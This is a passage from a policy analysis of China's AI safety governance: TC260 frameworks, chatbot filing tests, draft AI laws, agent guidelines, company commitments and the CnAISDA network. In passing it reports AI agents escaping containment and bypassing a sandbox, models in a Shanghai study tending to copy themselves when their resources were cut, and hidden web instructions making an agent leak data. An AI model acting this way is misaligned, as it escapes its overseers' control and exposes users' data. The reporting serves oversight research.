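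They did not name the models. Hugging Face, a model repository, investigated a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents that resembles the last case. In a similar incident in August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

The drafters wrote in the preface that AI was beginning to improve itself and accelerate its own development. They wanted people to watch whether its speed and direction would exceed human foresight and control. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, used very similar words at WAIC in July 2025, but the wording is ordinary enough that the drafters may not have taken it from him.

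The governing principles have also changed. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In version 3.0, it added risks to human survival and development, and called for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Another principle, which closely follows what Xi requested in April 2025, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. A nine-page appendix gives more practical detail on managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. But promoting innovation is still the "first priority" (第一要务).

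None of the three versions is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 3.0 was not mandatory but that regulators might use it as a benchmark when overseeing AI products. Regulators already use other voluntary standards this way, but they would need much more precise requirements to judge whether a company had done enough to prevent loss of control.

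The CAC may also have institutional reasons to keep publishing new versions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that annual updates let the regulator keep its influence over AI governance by drawing on TC260's technical expertise. A yearly update that adds new risks serves that purpose whether or not anyone enforces it.

### Turning the framework into standards

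A framework can still have an effect if officials turn its advice into detailed standards. Sheehan and Singer thought China would probably do this much faster than the United States. They saw the framework more as a guide for Chinese ministries and developers than as diplomacy. TC260 released it each September during China's cybersecurity week, a domestic event.

TC260 published a draft plan in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. The draft listed 24 current and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control, alignment and agent safety. It proposed a guide to building safety guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was actively writing it. A separate standards committee under the industry ministry published plans that March. It aimed to complete standards within two to three years, including some on interpretability, the study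 of how a model reaches its answers.

The first standards to take effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content. This fits the usual order of priorities in Chinese AI regulation, but labelling is also much easier to specify. An inspector can see whether a video has a label, while researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive.

In version 2.0, TC260 also proposed grading an AI system's risks by its level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. Ten days later, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard. Imposing stricter duties on more capable models would require some grading of this kind, but the grades will have no consequences until a regulator attaches duties to them.

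TC260 released a practice guide for AI emergencies a week after version 2.0 and five months after Xi had asked for emergency response systems. The guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and has four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. Companies are meant to form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, and report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found brief references in the guide to AI-driven cyberattacks but none to loss of control. A company that followed the guide would have a response team and procedures in place if one of its models escaped control, but its drills would have been for other emergencies.

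TC260 gave AI safety its own working group on 20 March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who proposed the "AI-45° Law". One of the vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in 2025. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". These appointments gave people who worry about frontier risk responsibility for writing standards.

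According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the priorities TC260 published in April 2026 were human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, data protection, the grading of applications and the assessment of companies' safety capabilities. Standards on agents and guardrails could address loss of control, but loss of control isn't listed by name.

### What companies must do before releasing a chatbot

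The most important binding process is the filing system under the generative AI rule, which took effect in August 2023. A company has to complete it before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots. The process has five main steps:

1. The company checks samples of its training data for illegal content and prepares a security assessment based on TC260's requirements.
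2. It compiles at least 2,000 test questions, a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse.
3. It tests the model. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of permissible questions, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.
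4. The company submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC and gives officials access to the model, so that they can put their own questions to it before release.
5. The provincial office passes a satisfactory application to the national CAC, which reviews it and publishes the names of approved services.

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national process, by the CAC's count. Companies that build a product on someone else's approved model usually go through a simpler local registration.

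The test questions must cover the 31 risks in TC260's requirements, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 |
| Discrimination | 9 |
| Commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright | 5 |
| Violations of individual rights, such as privacy | 7 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 |

All of these concern what the model says or the data behind it, and none covers deceiving evaluators, self-replication or helping someone build a biological weapon. TC260's 2024 passage on models that can deceive people or copy themselves is outside the list and has no test questions or pass mark. Content controls may incidentally reduce some misuse, because a model that refuses to promote terrorism will probably refuse some requests for help with an attack. But they provide almost no information about how an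 agent would behave with access to a company's servers.

Still, the filing system lets officials test a model before the public can use it, which safety advocates elsewhere have struggled to obtain. The CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities to this process without building a new one. But it would need different expertise, because an official who can recognise a forbidden political answer may not recognise a useful step in making a pathogen.

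The system also has gaps that more test questions could not fill. In a 2025 *Science* article, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts explained that the rules focus on companies that provide services to the public and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing, or publish its weights for others to modify. The group thought these exemptions were good for innovation but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people might misuse open ones. The group included Alibaba's Fu Hongyu and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, as Concordia AI noted.

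### The postponed AI law

A national AI law could fill these gaps. In 2023, the State Council announced plans for one, and two groups of legal scholars wrote model laws to influence it. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) led one group, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) led the other.

Both groups' drafts set special rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. An early CASS draft would have required government permits for AI on a "negative list" of risky systems and given foundation model developers additional duties. The CUPL draft created a category called "critical AI" for foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size or use. This category resembles the registration thresholds in the IDAIS statements.

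The government then became less definite about an AI law. By March 2025, the legislature's Standing Committee was promising only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI concluded that a comprehensive law appeared distant.

Zhang Linghan argued that this was a change of method, not a retreat. In essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she wrote that AI required changes throughout the legal system, such as new provisions on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law. This piecemeal approach works well for risks in an existing field, such as road traffic, where regulators already have relevant expertise. It is less clear which existing law should cover an AI system that copies itself to other computers.

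In a late 2025 essay, Zhou Hui described the existing rules as fragmented and poorly coordinated, and rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. He cited leading scientists' warnings about superintelligent systems and proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

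Zhou's proposal resembles the halting power that Andrew Yao and his co-authors requested in *Science* in 2024. The Ant Group case suggests that the Chinese government can probably stop a company's project without such a power. A legal power would still be useful because officials would have agreed beforehand on who decides and on what evidence. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive law.

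The scholars paid more attention to extreme risks in early 2026. CASS outlined a fourth version of its model law, which would require developers to monitor and assess foundation models and agents to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The CUPL group called for safety standards, early warning and accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI thought these risks were now more likely to appear in any eventual law, but could not say whether there would be one.

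Three years after the State Council's announcement, China still had no general AI law. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. Concordia AI reported that experts were still producing their own drafts that autumn.

Provincial policies could also lead to national rules, because China often tries out policies locally first. In her 2024 talk, Ng counted six provincial jurisdictions with policies on large models or AGI, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. These policies mainly promoted development but also had provisions on safety testing.

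### A cybersecurity amendment and guidelines for agents

Chinese legislators added AI to a binding law in October 2025, when they amended the Cybersecurity Law. The new Article 20, in the chapter on what the state will support and promote, commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. According to Concordia AI, the article creates no new obligations for developers and does not address any specific AI risk. It does give officials a legal basis for later rules.

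Officials moved faster on AI agents. After an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in February. In March, the national computer emergency centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a manual on the "safe farming" of lobsters, a reference to OpenClaw, and TC260 drafted a guide to using the software safely.

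In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers should become better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The security risks the guidelines list include poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and "operational loss of control", The Straits Times reported.

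The guidelines come closer to controlling AI behaviour than anything in the filing system. But guidelines rank below ministry rules, and phrases such as "improve their ability" are hard to enforce. Operational loss of control also covers ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. OpenClaw is a more obvious explanation for the timing than the scientists' warnings about extinction, because people were already installing it on their computers. Both could have contributed, since specialists who had spent years thinking about loss of control were available when officials needed advice on agents.

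### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. The companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, allow more external oversight, and advance research on frontier safety.

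CAICT followed up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken, and saw the follow-up as a sign of serious intent. However, the commitments have no binding enforcement, and a company could honestly report that it had a safety team without doing anything about loss of control.

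The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. Signatories promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, to say what they would do if a model reached it, and to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but none of them published a framework by the deadline, which some Western signatories also missed.

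The Chinese commitments were less demanding on this point because they put less emphasis on thresholds. Without a threshold, a developer does not have to decide in advance what would make it stop. The Beijing signatories, including Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had asked for that kind of decision.

A revised version of the Chinese commitments appeared at WAIC in July 2025, with additions on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed in December but did not join the second round. Its absence was conspicuous because it was by then China's best-known AI company. Its reasons are unclear, and its absence does not prove that it had stopped working on safety. In the *Science* article, DeepSeek employee Wu Shaoqing joined in urging Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their frontier safety measures. In February 2026, 13 companies signed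 further commitments on agents.

Tests of Chinese models suggest that the first promises had a limited effect. In late 2025, CAICT published safety results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai), all of which had signed the commitments in December 2024. CAICT rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When testers asked models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time. These results do not show how the models would have behaved without the commitments, but the signatories had clearly not made their models safe from misuse.

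The record since then is mixed. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. In September and October it described a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, curbs on cyber offence at Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. These are real changes in company conduct, and voluntary promises seldom produce such changes quickly. They came more than a year after the first commitments, when models had become much better at hacking, so the new danger probably contributed more to them than the earlier pledges did.

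### A laboratory's red lines

The most detailed Chinese attempt to set thresholds was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider harm to society. To assess a risk, researchers consider where a model will operate, what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

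The framework sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Developers can deploy models below the yellow line with routine monitoring. Models between the two lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework is much closer to the Beijing red lines than anything TC260 has written.

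The laboratory then tested 18 Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

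These results depended heavily on the test. In another paper, researchers from the same laboratory gave 21 models more realistic reasons to copy themselves, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in their operating resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Developers would have found the first set of tests much more reassuring.

The reassuring result on cyberattacks is also out of date, given the London signatories' warning and the break-ins that TC260 described in version 3.0.

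The laboratory can apply its framework to its own models, and its director now chairs TC260's safety working group. But the laboratory cannot stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing a model. A regulator could adopt the framework's thresholds, but none has made them binding.

### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT made its priorities unusually explicit in a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. According to ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, the report's four authors were affiliated with CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so they were close to the people who write and enforce rules.

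The report suggests ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe dangers that are likely and already visible in current systems have high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries have medium priority because they are common but less severe. Loss of control of an AGI has medium-to-low priority. The report describes it as extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

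This ranking is a defensible way for a ministry to divide its time, but it works badly for a danger that takes years to prepare for. By the time loss of control is likely enough to move up, regulators may have little time left to develop tests. For this reason, the IDAIS scientists asked governments to prepare early. Two CAICT researchers had signed the Shanghai statement four months earlier, but their signatures did not determine CAICT's priorities.

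The report also does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. This surprised Concordia AI, because CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned about it that July. The report observes that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered extreme risks such as a model's desire for power and its hostility to humanity. As the ChinAI newsletter noted, the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations.

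In February 2026, three months after ranking loss of control so low, CAICT widened its scope again with a second benchmark that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. It first tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the full set of frontier risks and publish the results.

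A participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 thought Chinese leaders had made AI safety a much higher priority but had not made up their minds about it. That would explain why officials have been willing to describe loss of control, plan standards for it and add it to a benchmark, but have left it out of the tests companies must pass.

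## Why did China create a safety institute without testing powers?

In February 2025, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs), which are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks. Some of the scientists who had warned of catastrophe had publicly asked for a Chinese institute, so CnAISDA is the clearest case of the scientists getting something from the state. But it exists mainly to talk to foreigners, and has no known authority to test Chinese models.

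### Rival bids and a slide at the United Nations

Britain and the United States announced the first AISIs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues, whose history of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews, found no sign that China would follow until June 2024. That month, BAAI's annual conference included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western speakers. Comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, led several of the Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese AISI.

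In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a Chinese AI safety institute so that China could take part in the growing international network, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (2024). The same month, the party's Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. Many observers took this as a hint that China would soon have an institute to test frontier models. A senior official in Jiangsu province encouraged that reading in a *People's Daily* article about the plenum's call. The article asked for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

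By then, several groups were competing to become the national institute. A Shanghai body launched in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, followed in September. The Beijing institute works for the municipality, which has the rank of a province, and appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. It also had national ambitions. It shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Meanwhile, websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese AISI.

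Zeng was promoting a national body as well. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and a slide from his September talk at the United Nations listed a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AISI. That is a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name, so someone had probably decided on a network and its name five months before the launch.

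The Internet Archive first captured a website with the same Chinese name that September, but the site listed no people or organisations. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts that in late October and early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its AISI. The plan was apparently waiting for official approval, or for the competing institutions to agree.

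China still had no AI safety institute (AISI) when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network had ten members, including Kenya and Singapore but not China, though some Chinese scientists joined parts of the meeting as individuals. DigiChina thought the lack of a Chinese AISI was at least part of the reason for China's absence.

Elmgren and Guest, writing that week, suggested several reasons for Beijing's hesitation. Rival institutions were still competing to be in charge. China also wanted to lead on AI governance, and copying a British and American idea would not help it look like a leader. And the Americans might refuse to admit a Chinese institute, which would be embarrassing if China had created one in order to join. These are informed guesses, since no official has explained the delay.

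CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, in English only and with many broken links. CnAISDA officially launched on 11 February at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some later sources give the launch date as June 2025, when Singer and colleagues published the first detailed study.

Xue Lan chaired the launch and Yao spoke. Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a report from Xue's own institute at Tsinghua, puts attendance at more than 60 experts and an online audience of over 140,000. Tegmark also attended and argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as new medicines do, but the organisation he was helping to launch had no means of imposing that requirement in China.

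### A network with its office at Tsinghua

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID

The two municipal institutes are not on the list. Zeng's bid for Beijing-AISI therefore failed, though CnAISDA's website lists Zeng himself among its leading figures.

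CCID is the oddest member, as it has done little work on AI risk. It provides support services to more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and may do the same for CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues also suggest that the government may have wanted someone to speak for industrial development among so many people worried about safety.

Tsinghua is at the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, and Yao, Xue and Fu Ying are all based there. Fu was CnAISDA's most prominent public champion, but she was not on its website when Singer and colleagues looked in mid-2025.

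CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts "development" before "safety", while its usual English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, with safety emphasised for foreigners and development for a domestic audience. That is plausible, because Chinese leaders habitually pair the two words and foreign AISIs have "safety" in their titles. However, the Tsinghua report on the launch gives the English name with development first in the headline and safety first in the final paragraph, so if there was a strategy, CnAISDA's hosts did not follow it closely.

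The Chinese name also calls CnAISDA a "network" (网络), which describes it better than "association". In June 2025 it did not appear to have staff, research teams or a budget of its own. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the same three researchers, reported no change in dedicated staff or budget that autumn, and the website still had no Chinese version. The table compares CnAISDA with the British institute, using Singer and colleagues' figures for the latter's establishment.

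| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests frontier models, for example for hacking and biological capabilities | None of its own, though some members test models |
| Research | Has its own programme, including work on safety cases | No known research team, though members do research |
| Full-time staff | More than 100 | None known |
| Annual budget | About £50 million | None known |
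| Foreign contacts | One function among several | Main function |

CnAISDA differs from the British institute partly in resources, not in legal power. The British institute was not a regulator either, and in its early years it needed companies' consent to test their models. But it had specialists ready to do the work when a company agreed, while CnAISDA has to rely on whatever its members choose to do.

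Some members were already working on safety testing or international cooperation before CnAISDA launched. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey from before the launch, recommended five Chinese bodies as partners for foreign AISIs. CAICT had a testing platform that checked models for gender bias and violent content, and apparently also for AI systems' appeals for their own rights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had a benchmark that covered help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. BAAI and Xue's institute were strongest in international cooperation. All four belong to CnAISDA, Xue's institute through Tsinghua.

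Neither TC260 nor its parent regulator, the CAC, is a member of CnAISDA. It therefore has much of China's expertise in testing for frontier risk but includes none of the bodies that decide what companies must do before releasing a model.

### Red lines and early warnings

At the launch, the organisers distributed an initiative with six proposals for international cooperation. Singer and colleagues reproduce it in English and Chinese. The third proposal, the most relevant to frontier risk, calls for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and to set early-warning thresholds for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival.

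This is close to the language of the IDAIS statements. The signatories in Beijing and Venice had already asked for red lines and an early-warning threshold, and Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng signed both statements. They or their colleagues plausibly brought the ideas with them, especially since the same few institutions were involved.

The Chinese version is weaker on this point because it calls for early warning (预警) of dangerous systems but does not mention thresholds. Setting a threshold would require someone to decide in advance how much capability is too much, whereas anyone could give a warning at any time. The difference may have come from the translation, but a Chinese official who read only the Chinese text would not have seen a request for thresholds.

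Unlike the Beijing statement, neither version specifies any red lines. The CnAISDA text encourages countries to spend more on safety research but omits the one-third share that the scientists had asked for elsewhere. Its requests are mostly to governments and "the international community", and it places no duty on any Chinese company.

The first proposal is for the international community to understand the most advanced AI systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. A power to stop their spread would have to cover open-weight releases, because no one can recall copies once people have downloaded them. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so acting on the proposal would have serious consequences.

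Fu took a different position the day after the launch, defending open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings in an article in the *South China Morning Post*. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. The two positions are compatible if no Chinese model is dangerous enough to stop, but CnAISDA has no procedure for determining whether one is.

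### Government support

Fu also wrote that CnAISDA had been "established with government support", as did the Tsinghua report on the launch. No official had yet confirmed this, but it was credible because two of CnAISDA's members are ministry think tanks, and Fu, a former vice-minister, was unlikely to invent state backing for a body that claimed to represent China abroad.

At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the NDRC said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI considered this the first public confirmation by an official.

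Huo did not say which part of the government had given support, or whether the support included money. Singer and colleagues had already suggested the supporter might be the NDRC. Huo's remark fits that suggestion, but he was speaking at CnAISDA's own event and may have been repeating the hosts' description.

### A victory for the scientists or a diplomatic front?

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a "significant victory" for people who had long warned about catastrophic AI risk. The sequence of events supports this view. Yao asked for an institute in July 2024 and spoke at its launch seven months later. The state also allowed its representatives to use the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" in a document for foreign governments, which was bolder language than the Central Committee had ever approved.

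Other countries were focusing less on the risk that advanced AI might be hard to keep under human control. France and India announced their own AI safety institutes in January 2025, both networks of existing institutions like China's, and neither mentioned that risk. If China had only wanted to match its peers, it could have launched an institute for deepfakes and bias. It is also unusual for China to back an AI body whose partners are mostly outside the United Nations, its preferred forum.

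The argument that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front rests on its purpose. It launched in a foreign capital, with a website that most Chinese officials would have no reason to visit. At the launch, Xue presented it as a way to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is a foreign policy document. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

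An institute without testing powers also placed no burden on Chinese developers. CnAISDA cannot delay a model's release or demand test results, and companies have felt little pressure to publish results voluntarily. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

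Those figures measure CnAISDA's influence only loosely, because the count begins four years before the institute existed and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. But a national safety institute with any influence over developers would probably have led more of them to publish test results by late 2026.

The two interpretations are partly compatible, because Yao and Zhang had asked for an institute that could join an international network, which the diplomats also needed. The scientists got the part of their programme that served the government's existing aims. The arrangement did not include their more demanding requests, such as compulsory registration and proof of safety before release.

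This also helps explain the lack of testing powers. Giving them to one institution would have meant choosing between Beijing and Shanghai, and between several laboratories with good claims to the job. A network let the government include most of the contenders. A new institution with strong testing powers would probably also have clashed with the CAC, which already examines chatbots before release. The launch also came three weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model had delighted Chinese leaders, a bad time to propose new requirements for developers.

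Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, sees the arrangement as normal for China. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he points out that Beijing also spreads responsibility for semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology across overlapping institutions. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's AISI was may have been asking the wrong question. He is right that a network can do serious technical work. It is harder to see how a network could stop a release, which requires someone with the authority to do it.

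### What CnAISDA has done since

After the launch, CnAISDA did little in public for five months. Its diplomatic work became harder in March 2025, when the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, barring American organisations from supplying BAAI with technology. The listing still allowed conversation, but left Americans unsure how much technical detail they could discuss.

Singer and colleagues had proposed the July 2025 WAIC as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on how seriously leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue took part, and Shanghai's executive vice-mayor gave the opening speech. A slightly expanded version of the companies' voluntary safety commitments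 was also issued at the session.

The result was respectable for an organisation without staff. Some influential people probably heard for the first time about technical verification and the risks of interacting AI agents. But the companies' promises remained voluntary. That October, Singer, Elmgren and Guest judged CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and said it had done little of substance about risks on a global scale.

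On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting at WAIC on testing frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes the programme.

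The talks were more technical than those in Paris. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models and named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Wei, his deputy at one of Tsinghua's institutes, spoke about safety benchmarks. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. Topics for open discussion included the role of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that CnAISDA's role was still unsettled after 17 months.

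According to the same account, CnAISDA will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards. Those would be domestic functions if CnAISDA carried them out itself. But the work presented that evening belonged to its members, and the account still describes CnAISDA as a platform for dialogue and cooperation. It mentions no agreement to test models jointly with another country.

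As of July 2026, CnAISDA had no known domestic function beyond any advice its members gave the government. Even its best-equipped member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lacked the power to inspect other developers' models. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds frontier models, so competitors would have good reason to object if it could inspect theirs.

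Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, was more pessimistic than Triolo about the demand for such testing. His contacts close to the regulators still used "safety" to mean security and control of information. He found that loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

Chinese institutions continued testing under their own names. In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for its own safety assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reported. Zeng's Beijing institute, still outside the network, developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic and existential risks.

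CnAISDA's diplomatic role also became less exclusive. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to set up official talks on AI between their governments, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Officials who can speak to each other directly need a semi-official association less, though they may still want its members' technical advice.

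Singer and colleagues predicted that CnAISDA would matter mostly by raising the standing of the people and institutions in it. Some evidence supports this. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, whom CnAISDA's website lists among its leaders, also help lead TC260's AI safety working group. But they may owe their TC260 posts to their jobs at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which were influential long before CnAISDA's Paris launch.

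## Did the scientists cause the change in official language?

Chinese scientists warned of extreme AI risk before party leaders did, and some of them advised the government, but this does not prove that they caused the change in official language. Matt Sheehan came close to crediting them in 2024, when he wrote that the party and government began to make clearer and stronger statements on AI safety as many elite scientists were warning of these risks. Singer and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that the experts behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership, citing Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo that April.

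The order of events is weak evidence that the scientists caused the change in official language, because other developments in the same years could also have caused it. China wanted a place in international talks on AI. The party was already worried about political control and network security. American companies released models that alarmed Chinese officials. Each explanation predicts somewhat different evidence.

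| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Issuing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' advice | After they warn or advise | Ideas specific to their work, such as AI copying itself | First the bodies they advise, then higher ones |
| A seat in global governance | Around summits and UN meetings | Strongest in texts for foreigners | Foreign ministry, and leaders speaking abroad |
| Political and network security | Steady, and older than the scientists' warnings | Rumours, spying and hacking | Internet regulator and Ministry of State Security |
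| Shocks from abroad | Soon after a foreign release | Whatever the new model can do | Many bodies at about the same time |

The change in official language may have more than one cause. Timing is the least useful evidence, because so much happened at once. In October and early November 2023 alone, Xi announced a global AI initiative, Chinese and Western scientists published two joint warnings, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Wording is better evidence, especially when a phrase is unusual enough to trace.

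### The history of "under human control"

The best wording to trace is the demand that AI always remain under human control. The science ministry's expert committee, led by Xue Lan, included it in the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI in September 2021. Sheehan calls this the first hint that concern about frontier safety was entering policy discussions. The norms came out 14 months before ChatGPT and two years before the Bletchley summit, so neither could have caused them.

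However, the committee may have meant something more ordinary. In the same norm, it wrote that people should be free to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it at any time, and to halt an AI system. The first two are consumer rights, and only the third resembles what Andrew Yao or Geoffrey Hinton worries about, but the committee did not discuss a system that resists being halted.

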